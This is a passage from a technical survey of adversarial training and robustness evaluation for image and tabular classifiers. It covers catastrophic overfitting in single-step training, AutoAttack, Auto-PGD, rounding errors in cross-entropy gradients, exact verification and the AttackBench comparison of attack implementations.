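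The amount of noise has to match the step size. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, while a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. Experiments by de Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth around each image, much as GradAlign does. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign until only the noise was left.

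N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with a third of the training computation. Training on ten-step PGD examples still produced more robust models, and the gap grew with the size of the allowed perturbation. Ten-step training takes more computation than one-step training, but the usual figure of ten times covers only the attack. Each update also requires a gradient for the weights, so the ratio of gradient computations is 11 to 2.

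On ImageNet, the same training method can give opposite results in different studies. At ε = 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM training collapse to 0.08% accuracy under PGD, while FGSM training with random starts kept 16.5% and N-FGSM kept 17.1%. At the same ε, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier seen training with random starts collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. They lacked the resources to repeat the run with other random seeds.

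### Causes and cures since 2025

Researchers still disagree about what triggers the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on what it calls abnormal adversarial examples, training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. The one-pixel network produces such examples. A few of them appear before the collapse, and the paper proposes a penalty that discourages them and adds little computation.

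*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a trigger pattern sets off in a network. It adapts two backdoor defences, fine-tuning the network and suppressing unusually large weights. The comparison fits label leaking well, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. *FastAT Benchmark* cites a 2025 method that tries to prevent the collapse by eliminating label information. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that does not show up in the training loss.

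These accounts may describe different parts of one process. An unusually large weight could create the bend that makes an example abnormal and lowers the gradient alignment, as the edge-detecting filter did in the four-filter network. Finding all these signs together would not show which came first.

The proposed fixes are just as varied. *SORA* (2026) groups most earlier fixes into added noise, penalties on the loss and step sizes that adapt during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a noise-free fix that relies on the choice of p-norm. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) says that N-FGSM prevents the collapse but that many other fast methods can still suffer from it.

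Single-step training can therefore produce a moderately robust network quickly, especially when the allowed perturbations are small. None of these methods is guaranteed to prevent collapse, so each trained network needs to be tested against a multistep attack.

### A cheap warning

To test for this collapse, Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on one batch of 128 training images at the end of each epoch. This takes 640 gradients, less than 1% of the 100,000 that an epoch of FGSM training takes on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. One batch is enough because the collapse is so large. If accuracy under this attack were 40%, the chance of the model misclassifying all 128 images would be about 1 in 10²⁸, assuming the images are independent.

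*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained on plain FGSM examples and used such a warning to switch to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. This rescued the training and supported the paper's view that random starts work because they let the network recover from collapses, which still happen occasionally with the recommended settings.

An evaluator can also compare FGSM and PGD accuracy on a finished network. FGSM overstates adversarial accuracy by at least the difference between the two, whatever the cause. A difference of 10 points is normal even for a network trained on PGD examples. A difference of 50 points suggests masking if the network seemed to withstand FGSM. On an undefended network, a large difference may only mean that one step was too crude.

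After running FGSM, an evaluator can check for some warning signs without computing more gradients, by counting the images whose loss FGSM lowered or by checking the model's predicted labels at several points between the clean image and the FGSM point. Wong and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations tend to lie further inside the box on a collapsed network than on a robust one. In the one-pixel example, the error is halfway along the FGSM step.

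The one-gradient estimates of Bai and colleagues should also help detect this failure. De Jorge and colleagues found that gradients grow by several orders of magnitude after the collapse. The predicted rise in the loss grows with them, so the lower estimate of adversarial accuracy should drop to zero or below while the upper estimate, which comes from FGSM, stays high. An interval that wide is useless as an estimate, but it is a reason to run more steps.

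A small difference between FGSM and PGD is weaker evidence than a large one, because some forms of masking defeat PGD as well.

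## Multistep attacks that overestimate adversarial accuracy

Many published defences have errors that PGD misses. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to re-evaluate more than 50 models from 35 papers, and kept its settings almost the same throughout.

On 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points on 13 models and 30 points on eight. On the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original. The original evaluation of that model had used a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 gradients per image. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on models with random components. Accuracy fell in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

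The table shows five of the largest drops, with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network for comparison. The budget is 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD, which is one part of AutoAttack, runs here for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.

| Defence | No attack | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernelized mapping (MNIST) | 98.9% | 64.3% | 30.5% | 0.0% |
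| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 26.9% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.3% | 68.7% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all units | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |

Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so small differences may be due to chance, but drops of 30 points are not. Three of the CIFAR-10 defences had reported accuracy at least several points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but all three are less accurate than it under AutoAttack.

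Even a carefully designed attack with many steps can overestimate adversarial accuracy. On three of the networks, a hundred steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy measured higher adversarial accuracy than the original paper had reported. Croce and Hein attribute such failures to fixed step sizes, the cross-entropy loss, and evaluators relying on a single kind of attack.

### Auto-PGD's step-size rule

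With a fixed step size, sign steps can keep jumping back and forth across a maximum. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust networks, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps for all but the smallest step sizes, and those did no better in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Auto-PGD leaves only the number of steps for the evaluator to choose. It begins with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box, and checks its progress at set times. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, the attack halves the step size if either of these holds:

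- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves at every check, the step size is ε/64 after step 93. The long first phase explores the box, and the shorter steps then refine the best point. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, adding a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one.

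Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best fixed-step version on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). When it lost by a clear margin, it was usually to the 2ε step, which does badly on most other models. Croce and Hein suggest that the models where it lost this way have misleading gradients, and that such long steps work as a kind of random search.

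The table shows accuracy averaged over the models. The fixed-step column is for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the fixed-step version that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

| Loss | Fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's score difference | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

The new step-size rule lowers the average by 1 to 2 points, and replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers it by 4 to 5 points. On these models, the loss therefore matters more than the step size, at least when the fixed step size is sensible.

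### When PGD is weaker than FGSM

A badly chosen step size can do much more harm. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions from 43 features of network traffic. They rescaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 and averaged the accuracy over attack budgets from 0 to 0.30. PGD always took ten steps. The last column of the table is calculated from the step size, assuming that the attack starts at the clean input.

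| Attack | Average accuracy | Largest possible change at ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.3% | 0.30 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 77.6% | 0.05 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 76.1% | 0.10 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 72.4% | 0.20 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 67.9% | 0.30 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 67.4% | 0.30 |

PGD beats FGSM only at step sizes large enough to reach the edge of the largest box. With α = 0.01, ten steps cover at most 0.10, so an attack with a nominal budget of 0.30 uses at most a third of it. A random start would place some features near the edge, but the attack still could not move any feature more than 0.10 from its starting value.

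Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so the short steps weaken the attack at large budgets such as ε = 0.30. At ε = 0.033, four steps in the same direction reach the boundary, and projection then holds the feature there. Rajhans and Khawarev give a different explanation, which rests on an arithmetic error. They write that the ten steps add up to the full budget at ε = 0.30, and they place the problem at small budgets, where they say that projection keeps the attack from reaching the boundary. They also regard the effect as specific to rescaled tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to pixels.

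The proposed remedy, α = ε/T, is only just large enough to use the full perturbation budget, because any step that reverses direction leaves part of it unused. At ε = 0.30, it gives steps of 0.03. Steps of 0.02 did slightly worse than FGSM, while steps of 0.05 did better.

An evaluator can ensure that a multistep attack never gives a looser bound than FGSM by testing the FGSM point along with the attack's own points, and counting an input as broken if the model misclassifies any of them. If PGD starts at the clean input, its first gradient is the one FGSM needs, so the extra test takes one forward pass. On the intrusion detector, this would have kept the average at or below 71.3% for every step size.

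Auto-PGD, as published, returns the point with the highest loss. The model may classify that point correctly even if it misclassified an earlier one, so an evaluator should also check the predicted label at every step. When Auto-PGD starts from a clean image, its first step lands on the FGSM point, because a sign step of 2ε takes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range.

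Including the FGSM point doesn't help on networks where FGSM itself fails, such as those that have gone through catastrophic overfitting.

### Cross-entropy and the scale of the scores

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it can make PGD useless. The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the scores,

g = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

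where p_y is the probability of the true label and the sum runs over the other labels. If p_y is close to 1, every weight is close to zero. The sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm in itself. But when the computer rounds an entry to exactly zero, its sign is zero too, and that pixel stays where it is.

In the re-evaluation, this happened on a ResNet-18 with 81.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 41.2% under Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by constants up to 1,000, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy became much more effective.

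DLR avoids the problem because rescaling the scores leaves it unchanged. Its denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For a correctly classified image, the numerator is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, so if the denominator used that gap too, the loss would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero.

For a targeted attack toward label t, Croce and Hein use

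−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

Suppose the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the true label scores 5 and the target scores 1. With the original denominator, the loss is −4/4 = −1 and stays there as long as the order of the scores does not change. With the new denominator, the loss is −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89 and changes with the scores.

Targeting nine labels in turn gave lower accuracy than the untargeted DLR attack on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks. On one network, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. This fits the three-label example, in which FGSM moved the input toward two wrong labels at once and reached neither. But the comparison favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted attack had five.

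### Rounding errors

Rounding can distort the gradient even without making it zero. Networks usually run in single precision, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Rounding can therefore shift p_y by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is a large relative error in 1 − p_y when p_y is very close to 1. For a network with two labels, the size of this error depends on the margin between the scores.

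| Margin | True value of 1 − p_y | Possible error from rounding p_y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.07% |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |

At a margin of 20, p_y rounds to 1 and the weight on the true label's score becomes zero. The rival's weight is its own probability, which is small but does not round to zero, so the attack still pushes the rival's score up but no longer pushes the true label's down. At a margin of roughly 90 to 100, depending on the hardware, the rival's weight also becomes zero and the attack stalls.

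Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, look for the rescaling that makes this error as small as possible. They multiply all the scores by

c = t/Δ,

where Δ is the gap between the two highest scores, and then compute cross-entropy as usual. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, the worst relative error is inversely proportional to c(1 − p), where p is the true label's probability after rescaling. If c is too large, 1 − p vanishes. If c is too small, the product shrinks with it. Their loss, T-MIFPE, chooses the t that maximizes the product and recalculates it at every step.

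With two labels, the best t satisfies t = 1 + e⁻ᵗ, which gives about 1.28. Yu and colleagues call the function they solve linear in t, but t also appears inside exponentials, so it has to be solved numerically. At a margin of 20, rescaling raises the product from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.014. An earlier loss, MIFPE, fixed t at 1. In this example it reaches 97% of the best value, so optimizing t adds little.

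Experiments support this. Yu and colleagues ran PGD with momentum for 100 steps, with a step size that started near 2ε and fell smoothly to zero. The table shows accuracy for four of their 15 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Score difference | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
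| ResNet-18 (Wong and colleagues) | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| ResNet-18 with vanishing gradients | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| WRN-28-10, margin-maximizing training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 networks, using only 100 gradients per image. Choosing the best t instead of 1 lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On the 15th network, the last in the table, T-MIFPE overstated adversarial accuracy by at least 7.3 points, and no other 100-step attack did better.

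Rounding is a convincing explanation for the network with vanishing gradients, where every loss that avoids the scale problem removes more than 30 points. It is less convincing for the other networks. Carlini and Wagner's score difference contains no exponentials and so avoids these rounding errors, yet it left 0.4 to 2.2 points more accuracy than T-MIFPE on 14 of the 15 networks. Rescaling also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the rival labels, which may account for much of the gain. Running ordinary cross-entropy in double precision would separate the two effects, because it reduces the rounding errors without changing the weights.

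### Four different attacks

Changing the loss and the step size still leaves an attack that follows gradients. AutoAttack therefore combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy:** one run of 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR:** 100 steps toward each of the nine rival labels with the highest scores.
- **FAB:** an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also with nine target labels and 100 steps for each.
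- **Square Attack:** a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. It uses up to 5,000 forward passes and no gradients.

None of the four attacks is reliable alone. Croce and Hein compared each model's accuracy under each attack with its accuracy under the strongest single attack on that model. The largest gap was 12 percentage points for targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

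Square Attack was the strongest on MNIST. On a public version of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, accuracy was 90.6% under each of the two Auto-PGD attacks and 88.6% under Square Attack. Even a perfect first-order attack could therefore overestimate adversarial accuracy. This result doesn't contradict the conjecture that PGD is universal among first-order attacks, because Square Attack isn't a first-order attack.

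Random search also helps when a model has no useful gradient. The k-winners-take-all network is discontinuous, and FAB found no errors on it. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, compared with 32.3% under targeted DLR. Tree ensembles are an extreme case because their output is constant between thresholds. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked one such model, a detector of phishing websites, with a method that estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time. This left average accuracy over the budgets at 98.0%, almost the same as without an attack, while Square Attack reduced it to 36.2%. In a separate test, raising the number of gradient-based steps from 20 to 200 made no difference.

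Models with random components need another change to the attack, because a single gradient may reflect one random draw more than the model's typical behaviour. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out the targeted attacks. AutoAttack reduced one such model's accuracy from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

AutoAttack has since become the standard test. RobustBench reports each model's accuracy under it, and Yu and colleagues use those figures as the reference for their own attack. Its fixed settings make results comparable and prevent the developers of a defence from tuning the attack badly, whether accidentally or deliberately.

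AutoAttack also can't adapt to an unusual defence, because its settings are fixed. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, and one of their results shows why it may not be enough. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the k-winners-take-all network, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues point to two later attacks that exploit more of a model's structure. LAFEAT uses features from inside the network and, they say, can outperform ensembles of attacks even though it isn't an ensemble itself. MORA is designed for defences that combine several networks, and the work on it showed that standard evaluations still substantially overestimate the robustness of such defences.

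### Comparison with exact verification

All these comparisons are between upper bounds on adversarial accuracy, so they can show that an attack failed but not that it succeeded on every vulnerable input. Exact verification can show whether it did.

Tjeng and colleagues found errors of 0.3 to almost 10 percentage points for PGD on four small MNIST networks. These errors make PGD look better than it is, because they are shares of the whole test set. The attack only has to break the images that the network classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under some perturbation within the budget. The next table, calculated from Tjeng and colleagues' error rates, counts only these images.

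| ε | Breakable images, share of test set | Broken by PGD | Missed by PGD, share of breakable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 11.3% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 43% |

At the largest budget, PGD missed more than two in five vulnerable inputs. On a network with ten times as many units, trained by the same method for ε = 0.3, PGD overestimated adversarial accuracy by at least 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 on the smaller network. The overestimates were smaller on two CIFAR-10 networks, at 1.6 to 2.0 points for ε = 2/255 and 0.8 to 1.1 points for ε = 8/255.

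When the nearest error was equally far away, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could exploit PGD's weakness near the edge of the budget by training a network so that as many images as possible have their nearest error just inside ε. The network would then look robust under PGD without being robust.

AutoAttack overestimated adversarial accuracy by at most 0.64 points on the one model for which Croce and Hein cite a certified lower bound, an MNIST network trained to be easy to certify. At least 93.32% of its test images are provably robust at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified. The model's original paper had reported 96.38%, which is at least 2.4 points too high. AutoAttack's result came almost entirely from Square Attack, since the best of the gradient-based attacks left 94.88%.

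Bounds are rarely this close. On an MNIST network with a single hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues' solver ran out of time on 16% of the images, so it could only show that adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.1 was between 69.2% and 85.6%. PGD's estimate of 88.5% was therefore between 2.9 and 19.3 points too high.

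## Comparing attacks at an equal number of gradient computations

AutoAttack finds errors that PGD misses, but it can take 1,900 gradient-based steps on an image that the model still classifies correctly, so part of its advantage may come from more computation rather than a better method. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 attack implementations under the same limit on computation. It also describes gradient-based attacks in common terms, which shows that many of them differ only slightly.

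### One algorithm with interchangeable parts

The common algorithm starts from an initial perturbation. At each step, it computes the gradient of a loss, turns the gradient into a direction, updates the perturbation with an optimizer, and adjusts the step size. After the last step, it returns the best perturbation it found. Six choices describe an attack, as these four examples show.

| Choice | FGSM | PGD | DDN | Carlini and Wagner |
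|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | fixed budget | fixed budget | minimum norm | minimum norm |
| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | score difference |
| Start | clean input | clean input | clean input | clean input |
| Direction | steepest ascent | steepest ascent | gradient, rescaled | raw gradient |
| Optimizer | plain steps | plain steps | plain steps | Adam |
| Step-size schedule | none | none | cosine decay | none |

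FGSM and PGD have identical entries because the number of steps is not one of the six choices. The scheme also omits PGD's random start.

A fixed-budget attack raises the loss within ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so a single run gives an upper bound on adversarial accuracy at every budget. The error condition has no useful gradient, and attacks get around this in two ways. DDN enlarges or shrinks its budget during the run. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead minimizes

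‖d‖ + c · max(M, −κ),

where M is the true label's score minus the highest rival score, κ is the margin of error that the attacker wants, and c sets the weight of the second term. Finding a good c takes several runs. (Cinà and colleagues print a minimum in place of the maximum, which would make the second term flat on every correctly classified image.)

This scheme classifies algorithms but gives no bound or rate for their error. The steepest ascent family has a bound of βε² on the shortfall of one step, and the Frank-Wolfe family has a rate at which the gap shrinks. Each result follows from what the members of that family have in common. In this scheme, the parts of the common algorithm are placeholders, so almost any iterative attack fits, and a Frank-Wolfe step could be added as another optimizer. The scheme helps researchers find the single part in which two attacks differ, which they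 can then vary in an experiment.

### Why a step is a poor unit

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, shows how much the computation in one step can vary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it to avoid PGD's need for a suitable step size for each network and a new run for each perturbation budget.

At the current point, FAB replaces the boundary between the true label y and each rival label l with a flat one. In the linear approximation, the distance to that boundary is

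|z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖\*,

where z_l and z_y are the two scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the distance unchanged, so the scaling that disables cross-entropy does no harm here. FAB picks the closest boundary and finds two points on it, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image. It moves to a weighted average of the two, or slightly beyond. If the model misclassifies the new point, FAB goes a tenth of the way back toward the original image and continues from there. It therefore follows the boundary while moving closer to the image.

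Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration of FAB. In the benchmark, one FAB implementation used 363 forward and 1,629 backward passes, or about nine backward passes for every two forward ones. This is consistent with computing one gradient for each of CIFAR-10's nine incorrect labels. An iteration of FAB would then take eleven passes, compared with two for a step of PGD, so running both attacks for 100 iterations would give FAB more than five times the computation.

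### The benchmark

Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. They wrap the model in code that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation, since some implementations return their last point even when an earlier one was better.

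The tests cover the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. Five networks are tested on CIFAR-10: one undefended, one with a certified defence, one with k-winners-take-all units, and two adversarially trained in different ways. Of the four ImageNet networks, one is undefended and three are adversarially trained. The attacks use default settings and come from six software libraries and their authors' own code. An implementation that supports several norms counts once for each norm. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its itemized counts add up to 650.

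Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to find the smallest successful ε. In the maximum norm, the search starts at 1/255, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one ε has failed and another has succeeded, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. If the search runs PGD ten times, each ε gets about 100 of the 1,000 steps. An evaluator who needs adversarial accuracy only at 8/255 could use all 1,000 steps there, so the ranking does not directly show which attack is best at a single ε.

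### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. These distances give the lowest known curve of accuracy against budget. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero, and A(0) the clean accuracy. An attack's score on one network is

(A(0)·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A(0)·ε₀ − area under the lowest curve).

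Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the lowest curve scores 1, and one that finds no error scores 0. The overall score is the average over networks.

Suppose a network classifies four clean images correctly, with these distances in units of 1/255.

| Image | Smallest distance found by any attack | Distance found by the tested attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
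| 4 | 4 | 6 |

Here ε₀ is 4, and each area is the average distance, with any distance above 4 counted as 4. The area is 2.5 for the lowest curve and 3 for the attack, so the attack's score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%. At a budget of 3, the model's accuracy under the attack is 50%, although its true adversarial accuracy is at most 25%.

If the fourth image is instead very robust, with distances of 40 and 60, ε₀ rises to 40 and the score to 98%. At a budget of 3, the accuracy measured by the attack is still 25 points too high. An attack can therefore get a high score despite a large error at the budget an evaluator cares about.

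The lowest curve is also only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, and errors that every tested attack misses don't affect the score. This matters most for the k-winners-take-all network, because the benchmark has no gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, which worked better against that defence.

### The ranking

In the maximum norm, these attacks ranked highest on CIFAR-10. FGSM is added for comparison.

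| Attack | Code | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | original | 97.6% | 629 | 584 |
| Auto-PGD | original | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| Basic iterative method | Foolbox | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| PGD | AdvLib | 93.2% | 1,000 | 990 |
| PDPGD (minimum norm) | AdvLib | 90.8% | 992 | 992 |
| FGSM | five libraries | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |

Targeted Auto-PGD has almost no lead over the untargeted version here. Its lead was larger in Croce and Hein's comparison, where it got more runs per image. On ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD again came first with 99.2%, ahead of the basic iterative method at 98.0% and AdvLib's untargeted Auto-PGD at 97.0%.

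Cinà and colleagues note that no first-place attack in any norm uses a fixed step size, and that nearly all the leading attacks set the length of a step independently of the length of the gradient. The best attacks only occasionally use momentum or Adam. Because the attacks differ in several parts at once, these patterns don't isolate the effect of any one part. The basic iterative method has a fixed step size and no momentum, yet it is within 3 points of the leader on both data sets.

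FAB scored higher than AdvLib's PGD on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, but on the k-winners-take-all network it scored 0.6%, compared with 82% for PGD. An average over networks can therefore hide an attack's almost complete failure on one of them.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library can affect the score more than the choice of attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network with a Euclidean budget, the basic iterative method scored 97.4% in Foolbox and 34.2% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

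Cinà and colleagues examined the code to find out why two implementations of Auto-PGD scored so differently. Under a sum-norm budget on CIFAR-10, the original scored 90.9% and the Toolbox version about 26%. The Toolbox version runs five restarts by default, while the original runs one. The extra restarts used up the passes at the first few budgets, so the search ended before it reached smaller ones. This is evidence against restarts only when they cut the search short, so it doesn't apply to attacks run at a fixed budget.

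The explanation for another gap is less convincing. On ImageNet in the maximum norm, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 97.0% and the original 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio (DLR). But on CIFAR-10, the original averaged 97.5% and AdvLib 96.2%. If the loss caused the 58-point gap on ImageNet, its effect must depend heavily on the data set or the networks. Running both losses in the same code would show whether the loss caused the gap.

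Running time does not reliably measure how much computation an attack needs. With the same number of passes, Foolbox's basic iterative method took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 282. When the benchmark processed one image at a time, both took about 10 seconds. The difference is probably because the search needs a separate budget for each image in a batch, which only AdvLib accepts.

### Where single-step attacks stand

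FGSM scores varied between CIFAR-10 networks, but five libraries gave the same scores for each network, as expected from such a simple attack.

| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM | PGD (AdvLib) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 56.2% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Certified defence | 84.1% | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 62.1% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 51.8% | 81.9% | 95.8% |
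| Adversarial training with augmented data | 60.3% | 95.9% | 99.8% |

FGSM comes closest to PGD on the network with the certified defence. One step works when the loss is nearly linear over the allowed set. Training for certification may keep it that way, but the benchmark did not measure curvature.

These scores do not compare FGSM with PGD at equal computation. FGSM used only 60 of the 2,000 permitted passes across all the budgets the search tried, and it has no way to use the rest. The search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget succeeds at all larger ones. FGSM can violate this assumption. On the one-pixel network, half a step caused an error and the full step did not.

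Low scores need particular caution because the published scores apparently give some credit for failed attacks. TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and computed no gradient, so it can only have detected images that the network already misclassified. It should score 0 by the formula, but its average in the tables is 61%, close to FGSM's 63%. The highest scores are little affected, because those attacks eventually succeed on nearly every image.

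### What each further step adds

Unlike AttackBench, which varies the attack and keeps the limit fixed, Mądry and colleagues' results for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show how accuracy falls as one attack takes more steps. The first gradient lowered accuracy by 31 points. Going from one gradient to seven lowered it by about 1 point per gradient, and going from seven to 20 lowered it by about 0.3 points per gradient.

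On their MNIST network, they also varied the number of restarts.

| Change to the attack | Extra gradients | Drop in accuracy | Drop per 100 extra gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 100 steps, one start | 60 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 1 to 20 starts, 40 steps each | 760 | 2.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 1 to 20 starts, 100 steps each | 1,900 | 2.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 40 to 100 steps, 20 starts | 1,200 | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |

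The first row doesn't prove that longer runs beat restarts, because the restart rows average over 19 restarts, and the first few probably found most of the new errors. A fair test would compare, for example, one run of 800 steps with 20 runs of 40.

Whether many short runs beat fewer long ones depends on how fast the chance of success grows with the length of a run. Suppose a 40-step run breaks an image with probability 10%. Five independent runs use 200 gradient computations and succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Two independent runs of 100 steps also use 200, but they do better only if each succeeds with a probability above 23%, about 2.3 times that of a 40-step run.

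### Steps to failure

An evaluator can plot accuracy against the number of steps from a single run of an attack by recording the first step at which the model misclassifies each image. Accuracy after t steps is the share of images that the model has not misclassified by step t. Checking the predicted labels requires no extra gradient computations.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded these steps on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. This small study by one independent researcher used a single network design with two convolutional layers and about 50,000 weights. Durgule trained one model on clean images and two on an even mix of clean images and 20-step PGD examples, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. For each model, he followed 3,000 correctly classified test images through 20 PGD steps from one random start. He measured accuracy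 separately, with three restarts.

The two adversarially trained models had substantially different accuracies under attack, and the distribution of steps to failure separated them clearly. Their average loss rose along similar curves, and the similarity between successive gradients didn't separate them clearly either.

Average loss can hide such a difference because it doesn't show how many images have a loss high enough to be misclassified. With two labels, the model misclassifies an image when its cross-entropy exceeds 0.69. If ten images all end at 0.65, the model makes no errors. If five end at 0.3 and five at 1.0, the average is still 0.65, but the model misclassifies half of them.

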